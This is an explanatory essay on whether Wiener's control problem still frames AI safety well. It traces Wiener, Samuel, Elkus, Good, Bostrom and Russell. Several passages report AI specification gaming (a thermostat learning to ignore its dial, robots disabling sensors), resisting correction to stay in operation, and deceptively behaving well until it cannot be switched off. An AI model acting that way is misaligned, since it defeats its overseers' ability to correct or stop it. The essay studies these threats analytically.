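# Is Wiener's Control Problem Still the Right Framing for AI Safety?

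## The question and the ideas behind it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field starts from a worry older than the field: that people will build a machine, give it a task, and find that they can no longer direct it or stop it in time. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave this worry its modern form in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which warned that machines able to learn could escape their makers' effective control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed current uses of the phrase "loss of control" and found that most refer to an AI system operating outside human control or oversight. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all address the risk in their safety policies.

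Not everyone thinks this is the right place to start, and two cases show why. In one that Chin and colleagues cite, AI agents working on the code of Amazon Web Services, a large cloud-computing business, inadvertently shut down services and disrupted communications around the world. By that account, the agents did something nobody wanted, including the company. In the second case, which is hypothetical, a landlord uses a program to screen applications for a flat. The program ranks people by a rule the landlord chose, applies it without mistakes, and stops when the landlord switches it off. The people it turns away had no part in choosing the rule and may never learn what it was. An applicant may still have a serious complaint about the program, even though nobody has lost control of it.

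Someone who takes the outage as the typical danger will want machines that reliably do what their operators want, but someone who starts from the rejected applicants will see such machines as better tools for the landlord who operates them.

### Feedback, goals and the control loop

Wiener's warning came out of a general theory of how machines and animals regulate themselves. Its basic idea is feedback, which means using information about the result of an action to correct the next one. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained feedback with a household thermostat. Someone sets the goal, a desired temperature. If the room is colder than the setting, the device increases the flow of fuel; if the room is warmer, it cuts the flow. Measuring, comparing with the goal and acting on the difference make up a control loop, which repeats for as long as the device runs. A railway signalman works in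 a similar loop. He pulls a lever, then checks an indicator in his tower to see whether the signal moved, because snow may have bent the arm. The signalman is part of his loop, whereas the thermostat's only human input is the setting on the dial.

A little algebra from the same book shows what feedback is good for. Call the setting X and the strength of the motor or furnace A. The device reports a share λ of its output back and subtracts it from the setting, so the signal that drives the motor is Y = X − λAY. Solving for the output gives

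AY = X · A / (1 + λA).

If λ is 1 and A is 100, the output is 99% of the setting. If the motor then loses half its strength, so that A falls to 50, the output is still 98% of the setting, whereas without feedback it would have halved. Strong feedback makes the result depend on the goal and hardly at all on the condition of the machinery.

Feedback can also destabilize a system, most easily when the information comes late. In the simplest case Wiener worked out, only a fixed delay separates input from output. Each correction then returns as a new deviation in the opposite direction, multiplied by the strength of the feedback. At a strength of one half, a room 4 degrees below its resting level swings to 2 degrees above it, then 1 degree below, and eventually settles. At a strength of 2, a deviation of 1 degree becomes 2, then 4, then 8. The limit in this case is a strength of 1, above which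 stronger feedback makes the swings grow faster. So a control loop can fail even when everyone agrees on the goal and it has been stated well.

The equation doesn't depend on who chose X. If a landlord fixes the thermostat at 15 degrees, the loop works perfectly even though the tenants have to wear coats indoors.

### What changes when the machine learns

An ordinary thermostat always applies the same rule. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, described a higher order of feedback, which he called learning, that changes a machine's general method as well as its next move. One of his examples was a telephone exchange from the Dutch firm Philips that recorded which numbers a subscriber rang most and gave those connections better service. Another was an anti-aircraft gun that would gather statistics on how its target flew and revise its own aiming rule to match, though as far as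 he knew nobody had built one yet.

Designers of a learning machine write a standard of success and a procedure for improving against it. The machine then develops its behaviour through experience, so they can predict less from its design than if they had written the behaviour themselves.

The landlord of the rented building might install a thermostat that learns, with instructions to keep the fuel bill low and complaints few. The device counts a complaint whenever a tenant touches the dial. By trial and error, it may learn to ignore the dial for an hour after each touch, because tenants then stop touching it. The complaint count and the fuel bill both fall, but the flats are colder than before. Neither the landlord nor the manufacturer told it to do this. A machine's specification is the stated goal or rule it is given, as distinct from what its makers want. Here, the specification was "few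 touches of the dial". Adam Elkus (2019) mentions similar stories from robotics in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, such as simulated creatures that exploit errors in the physics software when they are supposed to learn to walk, and robots that disable their own sensors to avoid detecting remaining work.

Alignment is agreement between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group intends or values. The word has no clear meaning until someone names that person or group. For example, a thermostat that ignores its dial is misaligned with the tenants who use it. It is also misaligned with the landlord if he wanted contented tenants, but not if he wanted few complaints and a low energy bill.

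Chin and colleagues build this relativity into the idea of control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist on asking who is in control and at what level. The landlord can be in control of the building while the tenants have lost control of their comfort. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, so "loss of control" has a much wider meaning than in most policy documents. Describing such cases requires looking beyond the machine to the sociotechnical system, which is a set of machines together with the people, organisations and rules involved in running them, studied as a whole. In the landlord's building, that includes the boiler, the thermostat, the landlord, the tenants, the lease and the applicable housing law.

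### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener (1894–1964) took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that guns could hit them. Cybernetics grew out of that work, as Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*. Wiener and his colleagues took the name from the Greek word for a steersman and used it for the whole theory of control and communication in machines and animals. After the war he refused to do any more military research. His biographer Steve Heims, in an introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's book, stresses how much he feared that the new techniques would concentrate power. Some people hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh that effect, but in 1947 Wiener called this "a very slight hope". He was thus already asking who would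 control the new techniques, so it is harder to set him against his later critics than the usual account suggests.

### What a framing does

The dispute is over framing, a term from the study of communication. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces Robert Entman's 1993 definition, in which framing something means selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. In debates about technology, a framing conveys who is supposed to be in control, what counts as failure and who must act.

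In the Netherlands, for example, an AI system wrongly flagged benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters. Chin and colleagues list this as misalignment between an AI system and the organisation that deployed it, because the authorities wanted to find fraud and got false accusations. Described that way, the fault lies in the system's errors, and the remedy is a more accurate system or closer checks on its output. Someone else could start from the decision to screen applicants by machine, and ask what part the applicants had in it and how they could contest a flag. The cause is then a choice by officials, and a more accurate system would not change that choice. Both descriptions fit the facts, but a complaint would go to a different office under each.

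### Elkus's three conceptions of control

Elkus wrote his essay to separate three ideas that people conflate when they say that humans must control technology. He argues that each has its own view of human agency, its own remedies and perhaps an audience that the other two cannot reach.

Elkus takes from Wiener the idea that the thing to control is a designed system. The danger is that a machine will carry out an instruction in a way its designer did not foresee, and the remedy is technical, which means learning to state instructions better, predict what could go wrong and limit the damage. Elkus calls the warning powerful and says that nobody can discount it, but he objects to its point of view. Wiener liked to illustrate the danger with the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom and cannot stop it. That tale is told from the point of view of the person who gives the order.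 Elkus sets beside it a vignette by the pseudonymous security writer SwiftOnSecurity about Jessica, a teenager with a hand-me-down laptop, no money for antivirus software and no time to study the free alternatives. Intruders end up recording her through her own camera and microphone. Perhaps no one set out to fail her, but computer security grew up serving armies and large organisations, and its protections are designed for users with their resources.

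The conception of control as social shaping comes from cases like Jessica's. It concerns who designs a technology, who benefits and who is left out. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in 1973 that problems of social policy are "wicked", meaning that they have no definitive description and that a plural society has no undisputed public good by which to judge a solution. If that is right, the landlord's thermostat has no correct setting for an engineer to find. The remedies are to bring social scientists and humanists into technical planning, to regulate with social bias in mind, and to give affected communities a voice in design and operation.

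This conception has its own weakness, which Elkus draws from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Knowing where a technology came from is not enough to predict what it will do. Military money shaped the early computer, but the counterculture adopted it anyway. Elkus's cautionary example is Robert Caro's story that the planner Robert Moses had overpasses on Long Island built low to keep buses full of poorer New Yorkers away from the beaches. Moses was undoubtedly prejudiced, which made the story plausible, but Elkus reports that later work discredited it.

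Winner also supplies the conception that Elkus finds darkest, in which people adopt a technology to improve their lives and come to depend on it so much that they can neither do without it nor imagine an alternative. On a small scale, this happens when people who use office software work around a bug for so long that they forget it is a bug.

| Conception | Who is supposed to be in control | What counts as failure | Who must act |
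|---|---|---|---|
| Designed system | Designers and operators | The machine does what they neither foresaw nor wanted | Scientists, engineers, technical officials |
| Social shaping | Everyone whose fortunes the technology affects | The technology neglects some of them or deepens existing inequality | Regulators, social scientists, affected communities |
| Dependence | People who live with the technology | They serve its upkeep and cannot leave it | No obvious candidate |

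The essay sorts concepts and supports its claims with stories, films and military examples, but offers no systematic evidence about AI. Elkus is openly partisan. He says that theorists of hostile superhuman machines rely on "incoherent and circular" assumptions about intelligence, but he does not show this. His argument is stronger when he says that anyone who imagines an adversary able to escape every possible safeguard has ruled out a remedy in advance. This is a valid objection to some extreme versions of the control problem, but not to concern about an agent that takes down a cloud service, because engineers can study and fix that kind of failure.

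### The answers and what would decide between them

People who would keep Wiener's framing think AI safety should still treat a machine's escape from its makers' control as the central danger, because nobody can use a machine well without being able to direct and stop it. People who would replace it think the field should start with who directs the technology, whose interests it serves and whom it harms, because an obedient machine serves whoever commands it. A third group would combine the two by treating machine and organisation as one sociotechnical system and asking whether each control loop works and who sets its goal. Dependence on machines doesn't fit neatly into any of these positions, because a society could gradually become dependent even if its machines were obedient and its design process was fair.

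Part of the disagreement is about values, which evidence will not settle, but three other points are open to evidence. One is what goes wrong in practice. The case for keeping Wiener's framing is stronger if most recorded harm begins with machines departing from their instructions, while the critics have better support if it begins with the instructions or the organisations that issue them.

Another question is who can settle a machine's purpose. Wiener told his readers to make sure that the purpose is the one "we really desire", which assumes a "we" able to say what it desires. Rittel and Webber give reasons to doubt that such a "we" exists for any large public question. Researchers can test whether members of the public can agree on goals for an AI system, and whether the system then behaves differently.

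The last question is whether the choice of framing has any effect. Elkus assumes it does, since he thinks each framing has a different audience and implies a different remedy. The disagreement is mostly about words if, under either framing, researchers would pick the same projects, the public would worry about the same things, and legislators would write the same laws.

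## What Wiener argued, and what Samuel replied

Wiener's 1960 article began as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959 to a scientific committee concerned with human welfare. He argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous as well as effective. He entirely rejected the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", and that a machine must therefore always stay under its makers' command, open at any time to interference or a change of policy. His evidence came from checkers (draughts).

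### The program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. At each turn it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. The score combined several features of the position, such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move and their control of the board, each weighted by its importance.

If the weights never change, an opponent can keep using any trick that works once. Samuel's program kept a record of past games and used it to revise the weights, so that positions typical of won games scored higher. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gives an example in which the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. Suppose that move A rates 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces, while move B rates 1, 3 and 2. With weights of 9,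 4 and 4, A scores 26 and B scores 29. With weights of 10, 3 and 2, A scores 25 and B scores 23, so the program now chooses A, although nobody told it to prefer that move.

Wiener and Samuel agreed on the fact the argument rests on, that Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did. Wiener wrote that it became markedly better after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, put the time at 8 or 10 hours. He had given the program the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it should count for or against a move.

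Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" keeps this claim modest. Samuel could still switch the program off or rewrite it. He had lost only the ability to foresee its play well enough to beat it, and he soon regained that. The program was clumsy in the endgame because it followed the same strategy at every stage. Wiener later acknowledged that Samuel, by his own account no expert, could win again after a little instruction and practice. But the program had learned to beat him, and it did so fairly consistently for a considerable period.

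### When a creature can outplay its maker

*God and Golem, Inc.* puts the same point as a religious puzzle. In the Book of Job and in *Paradise Lost*, God plays a kind of game against the Devil, one of his own creatures. If God knows everything and can do anything, there is no real contest. Wiener asks whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game against something he has made, and he thinks Samuel has done so.

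Wiener's discussion of learning games suggests three conditions that make this possible, though he does not list them. The first is that the maker lacks a complete theory of the game. In noughts and crosses, a person can work out the best reply to every position, so no program can surprise them. An all-knowing player could do the same in chess, but nobody had a complete theory of chess or checkers, and Wiener pointed out that nobody had one of war or business either. The second is that the machine can change its own method in light of its results, as Samuel's program did when it revised its weights.

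The remaining condition is a clear test of success. Wiener's counterexample is the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen changes the rules as she likes. Nobody can learn to win that game, because winning has no meaning in it. In checkers, even a child can tell who has won. Wiener expected people to use learning machines in many fields where someone would first have to invent the test, and warned that choosing it would raise many problems.

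How far a learning machine can drift also depends on what its designer has fixed. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had already distinguished between a constraint, which the machine cannot alter, and a preference, which is only a statistical tendency. If the designer of a chess machine builds in the rules as constraints, the machine can learn new tactics and will still play chess, but if he leaves the rules open to learning, it may start doing something else without notice.

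### Understanding that arrives too late

A surprising move in checkers does no harm, but in Wiener's argument, surprising behavior becomes dangerous when the machine is also fast. He conceded that people may be able to understand any machine they build, given enough time. That might take years or generations, while the machine might finish its task in minutes. To prevent a disaster, he wrote, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise they may understand the problem correctly but too late to act, like a driver who brakes after the car has hit a wall.

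Learning makes it harder for the programmer to keep up. Because the machine works out its own policy, he never thinks through many of the steps that lead to a decision. He may be unable to tell what a particular move is for while there is still time to stop it.

Wiener compared this position to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot sense where his limbs are, so he falls when he tries to stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know until too late that he should press it. Wiener remarked that the sorcerer's apprentice would have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he could not sell, before he learned that he should have stopped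 production six months earlier.

Wiener gave no formula for this problem of time scales. A short calculation, which is not his, illustrates it. Let x(t) be the amount by which a machine's result differs from what its overseer wants after step t. The overseer sees the result d steps late, and at each step he removes a fraction k of the deviation he sees:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

In the delayed loop of the previous section, the deviation consisted entirely of the returning correction. Here, a deviation stays until someone removes it, so the limits are different. Trying a solution of the form x(t) = rᵗ gives

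rᵈ⁺¹ − rᵈ + k = 0,

and deviations die out only if every root r has a size below 1. At the edge of stability, the system swings back and forth for ever at a constant size. Setting r = e^(iθ) then gives θ = π/(2d+1) and k = 2·sin(θ/2). Correction is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 2·sin(π/(4d+2)).

| Delay d, in machine steps | Upper limit of k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
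| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.016 |

Suppose an overseer removes half of whatever deviation he sees at each step. With no delay, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.5, then to 0.25, and soon disappears. Now suppose he sees the deviation 10 steps late, and it has stood at 1 for some time before he starts. For eleven steps he keeps seeing 1 and subtracting 0.5, which takes the true deviation to −4.5. It reaches −4.75 before it turns, and the next swing goes up to 18.75. By following the same sensible rule, he has made the deviation far worse than if he had done nothing.

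The overseer could stay within the limit by correcting more gently, but then each deviation lasts longer. Gentle correction also fails if the deviation grows by itself. With a delay of 10 steps and growth of a tenth or more per step, no value of k will bring it under control. The overseer can get round these limits if he can predict what the machine will do in the next 10 steps and correct for that. Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with performance has a practical purpose, because understanding makes this prediction possible. If engineers make the machine ten times faster while people react no faster, the delay rises from 10 steps to 100, and the overseer must predict ten times as many steps ahead.

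The equation describes a single quantity that someone can adjust up or down, whereas an off switch ends the process at once. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped the process at any time, but that didn't help him because he learned what was happening too late. An off switch also doesn't help once the machine has done something irreversible.

### Winning on points

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought people would probably use learning machines to decide when to launch the weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to teach it anything. It would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to write the game's scoring rules. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well follow its programming exactly and still find a policy that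 won on points but destroyed the country.

He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a wish-granting talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is offering £200 as consolation. Wiener drew the lesson that magic grants exactly what someone asks for, whether or not it is what he should have asked for or what he meant.

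Wiener was less consistent about which machines behave like this. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared the monkey's paw to a machine that cannot learn. He compared a machine that can learn to the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who means to kill the fisherman who frees him, because a learning machine is not obliged to decide as its makers would have. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. The two descriptions fit together if a learning machine is literal about ends but finds its own means. Samuel's program pursued only victory by the rules of checkers, but it found its own way to win. The combination is worse than either trait alone, because the machine follows its makers' request to the letter and they cannot foresee how it will do so.

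The control problem is usually stated in the form Wiener gave it in his 1960 article. He considered machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that the people using them lack the data to intervene before the machine has finished. He wrote that these people had better be quite sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's warning applies only to people who cannot watch the machine and correct it as it works. Those who can don't need to state their purpose perfectly at the start. Wiener later observed that people usually get what they want this way, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. In his phrase, "the feedback goes through us". The risk rises greatly when engineers put all the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. He said he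 would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over.

People can therefore meet the condition either by getting the purpose right in advance or by staying in a position to correct it. Wiener doubted that they could rely on the first, since it would require them to foresee every step of the process. He also thought fail-safe devices were of little use against a danger that nobody has recognised. An engineer can design a pump to break down by emptying itself instead of exploding, but only because he already knows that pumps can explode.

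Wiener's practical proposals kept people in the process. A translation machine could offer several versions of each sentence and leave the choice to an expert, who would also teach it by correcting its work. A machine could pick out facts for a doctor to use in a diagnosis, but it should not complete the diagnosis alone. He thought a machine that did so would sooner or later cause much illness and many deaths.

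### Intelligence and obedience

The 1960 article also discusses slavery, which Wiener considered contradictory as well as cruel. The owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to be useful but also obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome had ended up directing less intelligent masters. He thought increasingly capable machines would bring closer the future imagined by Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist whose *Erewhon* described machines conquering mankind.

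The comparison with a Greek slave is the weakest part of the article. The Greek had wishes before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence helped him satisfy them against his master's interests. Nothing Wiener says about checkers shows that a machine acquires wishes as it becomes more intelligent. Still, someone who lets a machine choose the means to an end gives up many decisions he would otherwise have made, and if he takes them all back, he loses most of the benefit of the machine's intelligence. This explains how an owner can lose detailed control of a machine, but it does not show that the machine comes to dominate him.

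### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* has an abridged version of the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are those of the human programmer, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer has laid down. Except for the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes a phrase missing from the abridged text, "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel was defending the belief that Wiener had attacked at the start of his lecture.

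Whether Samuel's reply succeeds depends on what "put in" means. If it means that the program and its experience determine everything the machine does, Samuel was right. Wiener agreed in 1964 that, in one sense, the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But that does not mean the designer had foreseen it. If Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a while he could not. Samuel's own summary of the work also reports that he did not know the right weights when he started; he had put in a procedure for finding them.

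The bottle factory's owner asks for maximum productivity, gets it, and goes bankrupt, even though the machine has no will, does not malfunction and adds no purpose of its own. The war machine that wins on points fails in the same way. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes well how such failures happen, because a programmer can state an aim without working out everything that follows from it. Wiener's main argument requires a machine that finds its own means, a test of success that differs from what people want, and an overseer who learns too late what is happening. Samuel's denial that machines have wills doesn't rule out any of these.

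Samuel claimed that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. This leaves out Wiener's position on checkers, which requires no theory of the will. Wiener held that fixed rules applied to new experience can produce results their author did not expect.

Samuel's reply is stronger against the slavery argument, where Wiener compared machines to people with interests of their own. It also has some force against Wiener's habit of writing about genies and the "tactical intentions" of machines, which made his case sound more mysterious than it was. Samuel was right that the intentions come from people. If a factory ruins its owner, or a missile system destroys a city, people chose its goal and put it into service.

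Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and argued that people ought to hand many difficult problems over to it. In March 1981 he sent Wiener's editor, Pesi Masani, his comments on Wiener's 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Wiener had said there that machines were dangerous because they gave material form to human stupidity and shortcomings, not because they had a will of their own. Samuel (1981) found the paper level-headed and thought this point was still true. But he saw an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation in Wiener's later writings, including the 1960 article, and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

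Samuel observed in his notes that the automatic factory had arrived more slowly than Wiener expected, because engineers had underestimated how hard it is for a machine to see, and that computers had gone further in handling information than Wiener thought possible. Both observations count against Wiener as a forecaster. They do not bear on his conditional warning about machines that learn, act quickly and cannot easily be corrected, since Samuel discussed no case in which people had entrusted an important decision to such a machine. Samuel also conceded that Wiener's assessment of the automatic factory's impact on society was still valid.

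Samuel was right that Wiener's emphasis had changed, and Samuel's own work probably helps to explain why. In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener wrote that the time was not yet ripe for a chess machine that learned, although it was probably not far off. He also said that machines could not yet deal with the great range of possibilities in human life, and that this had so far kept them from dominating people. By 1960 he could point to Samuel's learning program, which had beaten Samuel.

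### The people who give the orders

Samuel complained that followers of Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings, but much of what Wiener had published before 1960 was about those failings. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from *Cybernetics*, considered what automatic machines would do to workers. He expected the automatic factory as soon as anyone put as much effort into it as had gone into wartime radar. It would supply the economic equivalent of slave labour without the cruelty to slaves. But he thought workers who competed with the machine would have to accept the conditions of slave labour, as workers who compete with slaves do.

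Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, since no labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The new one would devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing to sell "that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener did not know whether relieving people of disagreeable work would turn out well, but he was sure that nobody should judge it by the money it saved. He wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling.

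Wiener took his warning to one or two senior people in the CIO, a federation of American labour unions, who gave him an intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but nothing more came of it. He and they thought union officials knew how to handle disputes over wages and working conditions but were unprepared for the larger technical and political questions on which the existence of labour depended. He also concluded that scientists could not suppress the new techniques, because if the scrupulous ones stopped, they would leave the field to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He thought the best they could do was help the public understand what was happening and work in fields far from war and exploitation. Even then, he expected their work to add to the concentration of power, which he believed always ends up with the least scrupulous.

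Wiener raised the same issue about weapons. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he refused and sent his reply to other scientists. The *Atlantic Monthly* printed the reply in January 1947. He wrote that scientists who do such work end up giving unlimited power to the people they least trust to use it, as the atomic bomb had shown. He was worried about the people who would control the missiles, not about the missiles failing to do what those people wanted.

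*The Human Use of Human Beings* came out in 1950 as a popular account of cybernetics with an openly political aim. In a passage from the original text that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 reprint, Wiener criticised forms of organisation in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal he attributed to fascists and to strong men in business and government. He wished to devote the book to "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". In feedback terms, he objected to organisations that send commands to people and take no correction from them.

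The second edition, of 1954, has a milder purpose. Its preface presents the book as a study of how the statistical physics of Willard Gibbs had changed modern life and thought. It omits most of the original's closing attack on American politics, including a passage that accused military and business leaders of admiring and adopting Soviet propaganda methods. Heims, who misses the original's bluntness, links the cuts to the anti-communist atmosphere of the time. The hearings against J. Robert Oppenheimer took place that year, and Heims thinks it unsurprising that a publisher would prefer another focus. Wiener was busy with other work but must have agreed to the changes. Heims's explanation is plausible, though he cites no letter or record of the publisher's reasons.

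The revision kept the social warning in the rest of the book. The 1954 text discusses the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had imagined when he reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. The machine would gather information about production, markets and public opinion, and calculate how events were likely to develop. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because people change the rules of social life as they go. He thought its predictions could be stable only if most people were kept ignorant or willingly left their decisions to a privileged few.

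Wiener's comment reads almost like a criticism of the control problem. He thought the real danger was that a person or group might use machines like Dubarle's to increase their control over everyone else. He did not fear that the machine itself would gain autonomous control over humanity, because it was far too crude. Political leaders might even increase their control without a machine, by techniques that took as little account of human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He thought policy makers on both sides of the Cold War were already doing something like this by applying game theory to military planning and propaganda.

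### One argument or two?

Wiener's original warning arguably had two halves. In the first, people give a machine a purpose and then find that they cannot correct what it does. In the second, the machine serves the people who command it, and everyone else loses power to them. Both appear in his books from 1948 to 1964, but a reader of the 1960 article alone could easily miss the second. That article's moral questions are mainly about a human being and a machine in a joint enterprise, and it does not discuss unions or the concentration of power. In its closing section, Wiener moves from machines to institutions, but only to science. He notes that individual scientists see just a small part of a process that lasts for generations, and that they cannot assume that using its results faster will make people better off.

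The best evidence that Wiener saw a connection is a passage near the end of the governing-machine chapter, where he extends the term "machine" to organisations. He wrote that when people serve as cogs and levers in an organisation, it makes little difference that the parts are flesh and blood. Bureaus, armies, laboratories and corporations, he argued, can all act like the monkey's paw and will give the wrong answers to people who ask the wrong questions. He applied the warning about a badly stated purpose to institutions six years before he published its best-known version.

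*God and Golem, Inc.* also connects the two halves by describing people who would rather not supervise their machines at all, whom Wiener called gadget worshippers. They are impatient with unpredictable human beings and like subordinates that never talk back. They may also want a seemingly objective device to blame for a dangerous decision. The scoring of the war game depends on people like this too. Nobody has experienced a war in which both sides use atomic weapons, so someone has to guess the damage. People who guess low can pass for patriots, and Wiener noted that generals and missile companies have reasons to welcome their estimates. A machine trained on those estimates would pursue the wrong goal because of who had been allowed to set it.

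Wiener connected the two dangers in these passages, but he did not build a single theory of them, and he had strong doubts about applying the mathematics of cybernetics to society. In 1948 he described employers and workers whose interests conflict, while in 1960 he wrote of the purpose that "we" desire as if there were only one, which leaves a gap between the two accounts. His bottle factory counts as a failure because its owner did not get what he wanted, and Wiener does not ask what its workers would have told it to maximise.

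## The case for keeping Wiener's framing

Most people who defend Wiener's framing rely on his warning about machines that nobody can correct in time, and say much less about his fear of the people who command the machines. The argument narrowed in this way over about sixty years, and gained several premises during that time.

### From Good to Russell

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a collaborator of Alan Turing, took up the subject in 1962 with few of Wiener's fears. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he agreed that the old saying that computers do only what their programmers tell them had begun to "wear thin". Programs now played checkers and proved simple theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found. He suggested elsewhere that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic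 of its decision.

Good's main addition was the idea of a machine that designs better machines. He thought the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed it would come in 1978.

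I. J. Good was cheerful about all this. He touched on Wiener's worry about purpose only in a passing remark that the machines should be properly "motivated". He saw the danger as conflict between rival machines, and his remedy was a single oracle controlled by the United Nations. In a better-known 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

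The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* (2014) to that condition. He took self-improving machines from Good and the literal-minded pursuit of a goal from Wiener, and added two claims about motives. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not come to share human values. The second is that very different final goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. This second claim explains how a machine could have a reason to resist correction even if its only final goal is the one its makers gave it, which Wiener's comparison of machines with Greek slaves had not explained.

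Bostrom also thought a machine might behave well while it was weak, because doing so served its goal, and stop once nobody could switch it off. If so, people cannot rely on checking intermediate results, as Wiener hoped they could.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, returned to Wiener's sentence about purpose in *Human Compatible* (2019). He traced the danger to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give the machine a fixed objective and it optimises that objective, including any mistakes in it. Russell proposed instead that the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what these are and learn about them from human behaviour. Wiener doubted that people could get the purpose right in advance, and Russell's design doesn't require them to. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) includes Russell's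 view that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward seems "feasible but not easy". Russell expected commercial pressure to help, because a domestic robot that cooked the family cat for dinner would put its whole industry out of business.

| Author | Kept from Wiener | Added | Dropped or played down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Programs can surprise and outdo their authors | Machines that design better machines | The badly chosen purpose, at first |
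| Bostrom | Literal pursuit of a badly chosen goal | Staying in operation serves almost any goal | Trust in watching and correcting; human concentration of power as the main concern |
| Russell | The danger of a fixed purpose; people inside the loop | A machine uncertain about its own purpose | The need to state the purpose correctly in advance |

### The argument in premises

The case for keeping Wiener's framing is strongest with few of these additions. It needs only the following premises, not a date for superintelligence or a theory of explosive progress.

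1. People will give machines goals and let them choose the means, because this is what makes the machines useful.
2. Nobody can state a goal so completely that every means of reaching it is acceptable.
3. People must therefore be able to correct or stop a machine while it runs.
4. They cannot do this if the machine acts before they understand what it is doing, or if it prevents them from intervening.
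5. Laws, votes, contracts and company boards direct a running machine only through people who can correct or stop it.

Therefore, no social arrangement can direct a system that is beyond anyone's control. Suppose the tenants of the rented building win the right to set the temperature by majority vote. If the thermostat has learned to run regardless of its dial setting, even a fair vote won't change the temperature.

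The argument shows that directing a machine well requires control over it, but some of its defenders want it to show more. Control may be necessary and still deserve only a small share of the attention. A bus service needs brakes, yet most arguments about bus services are about routes and fares. The argument also applies only to machines that are already running. A law against building or installing a machine restricts people, and it can succeed even if nobody could have controlled the machine.

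### The off-switch game

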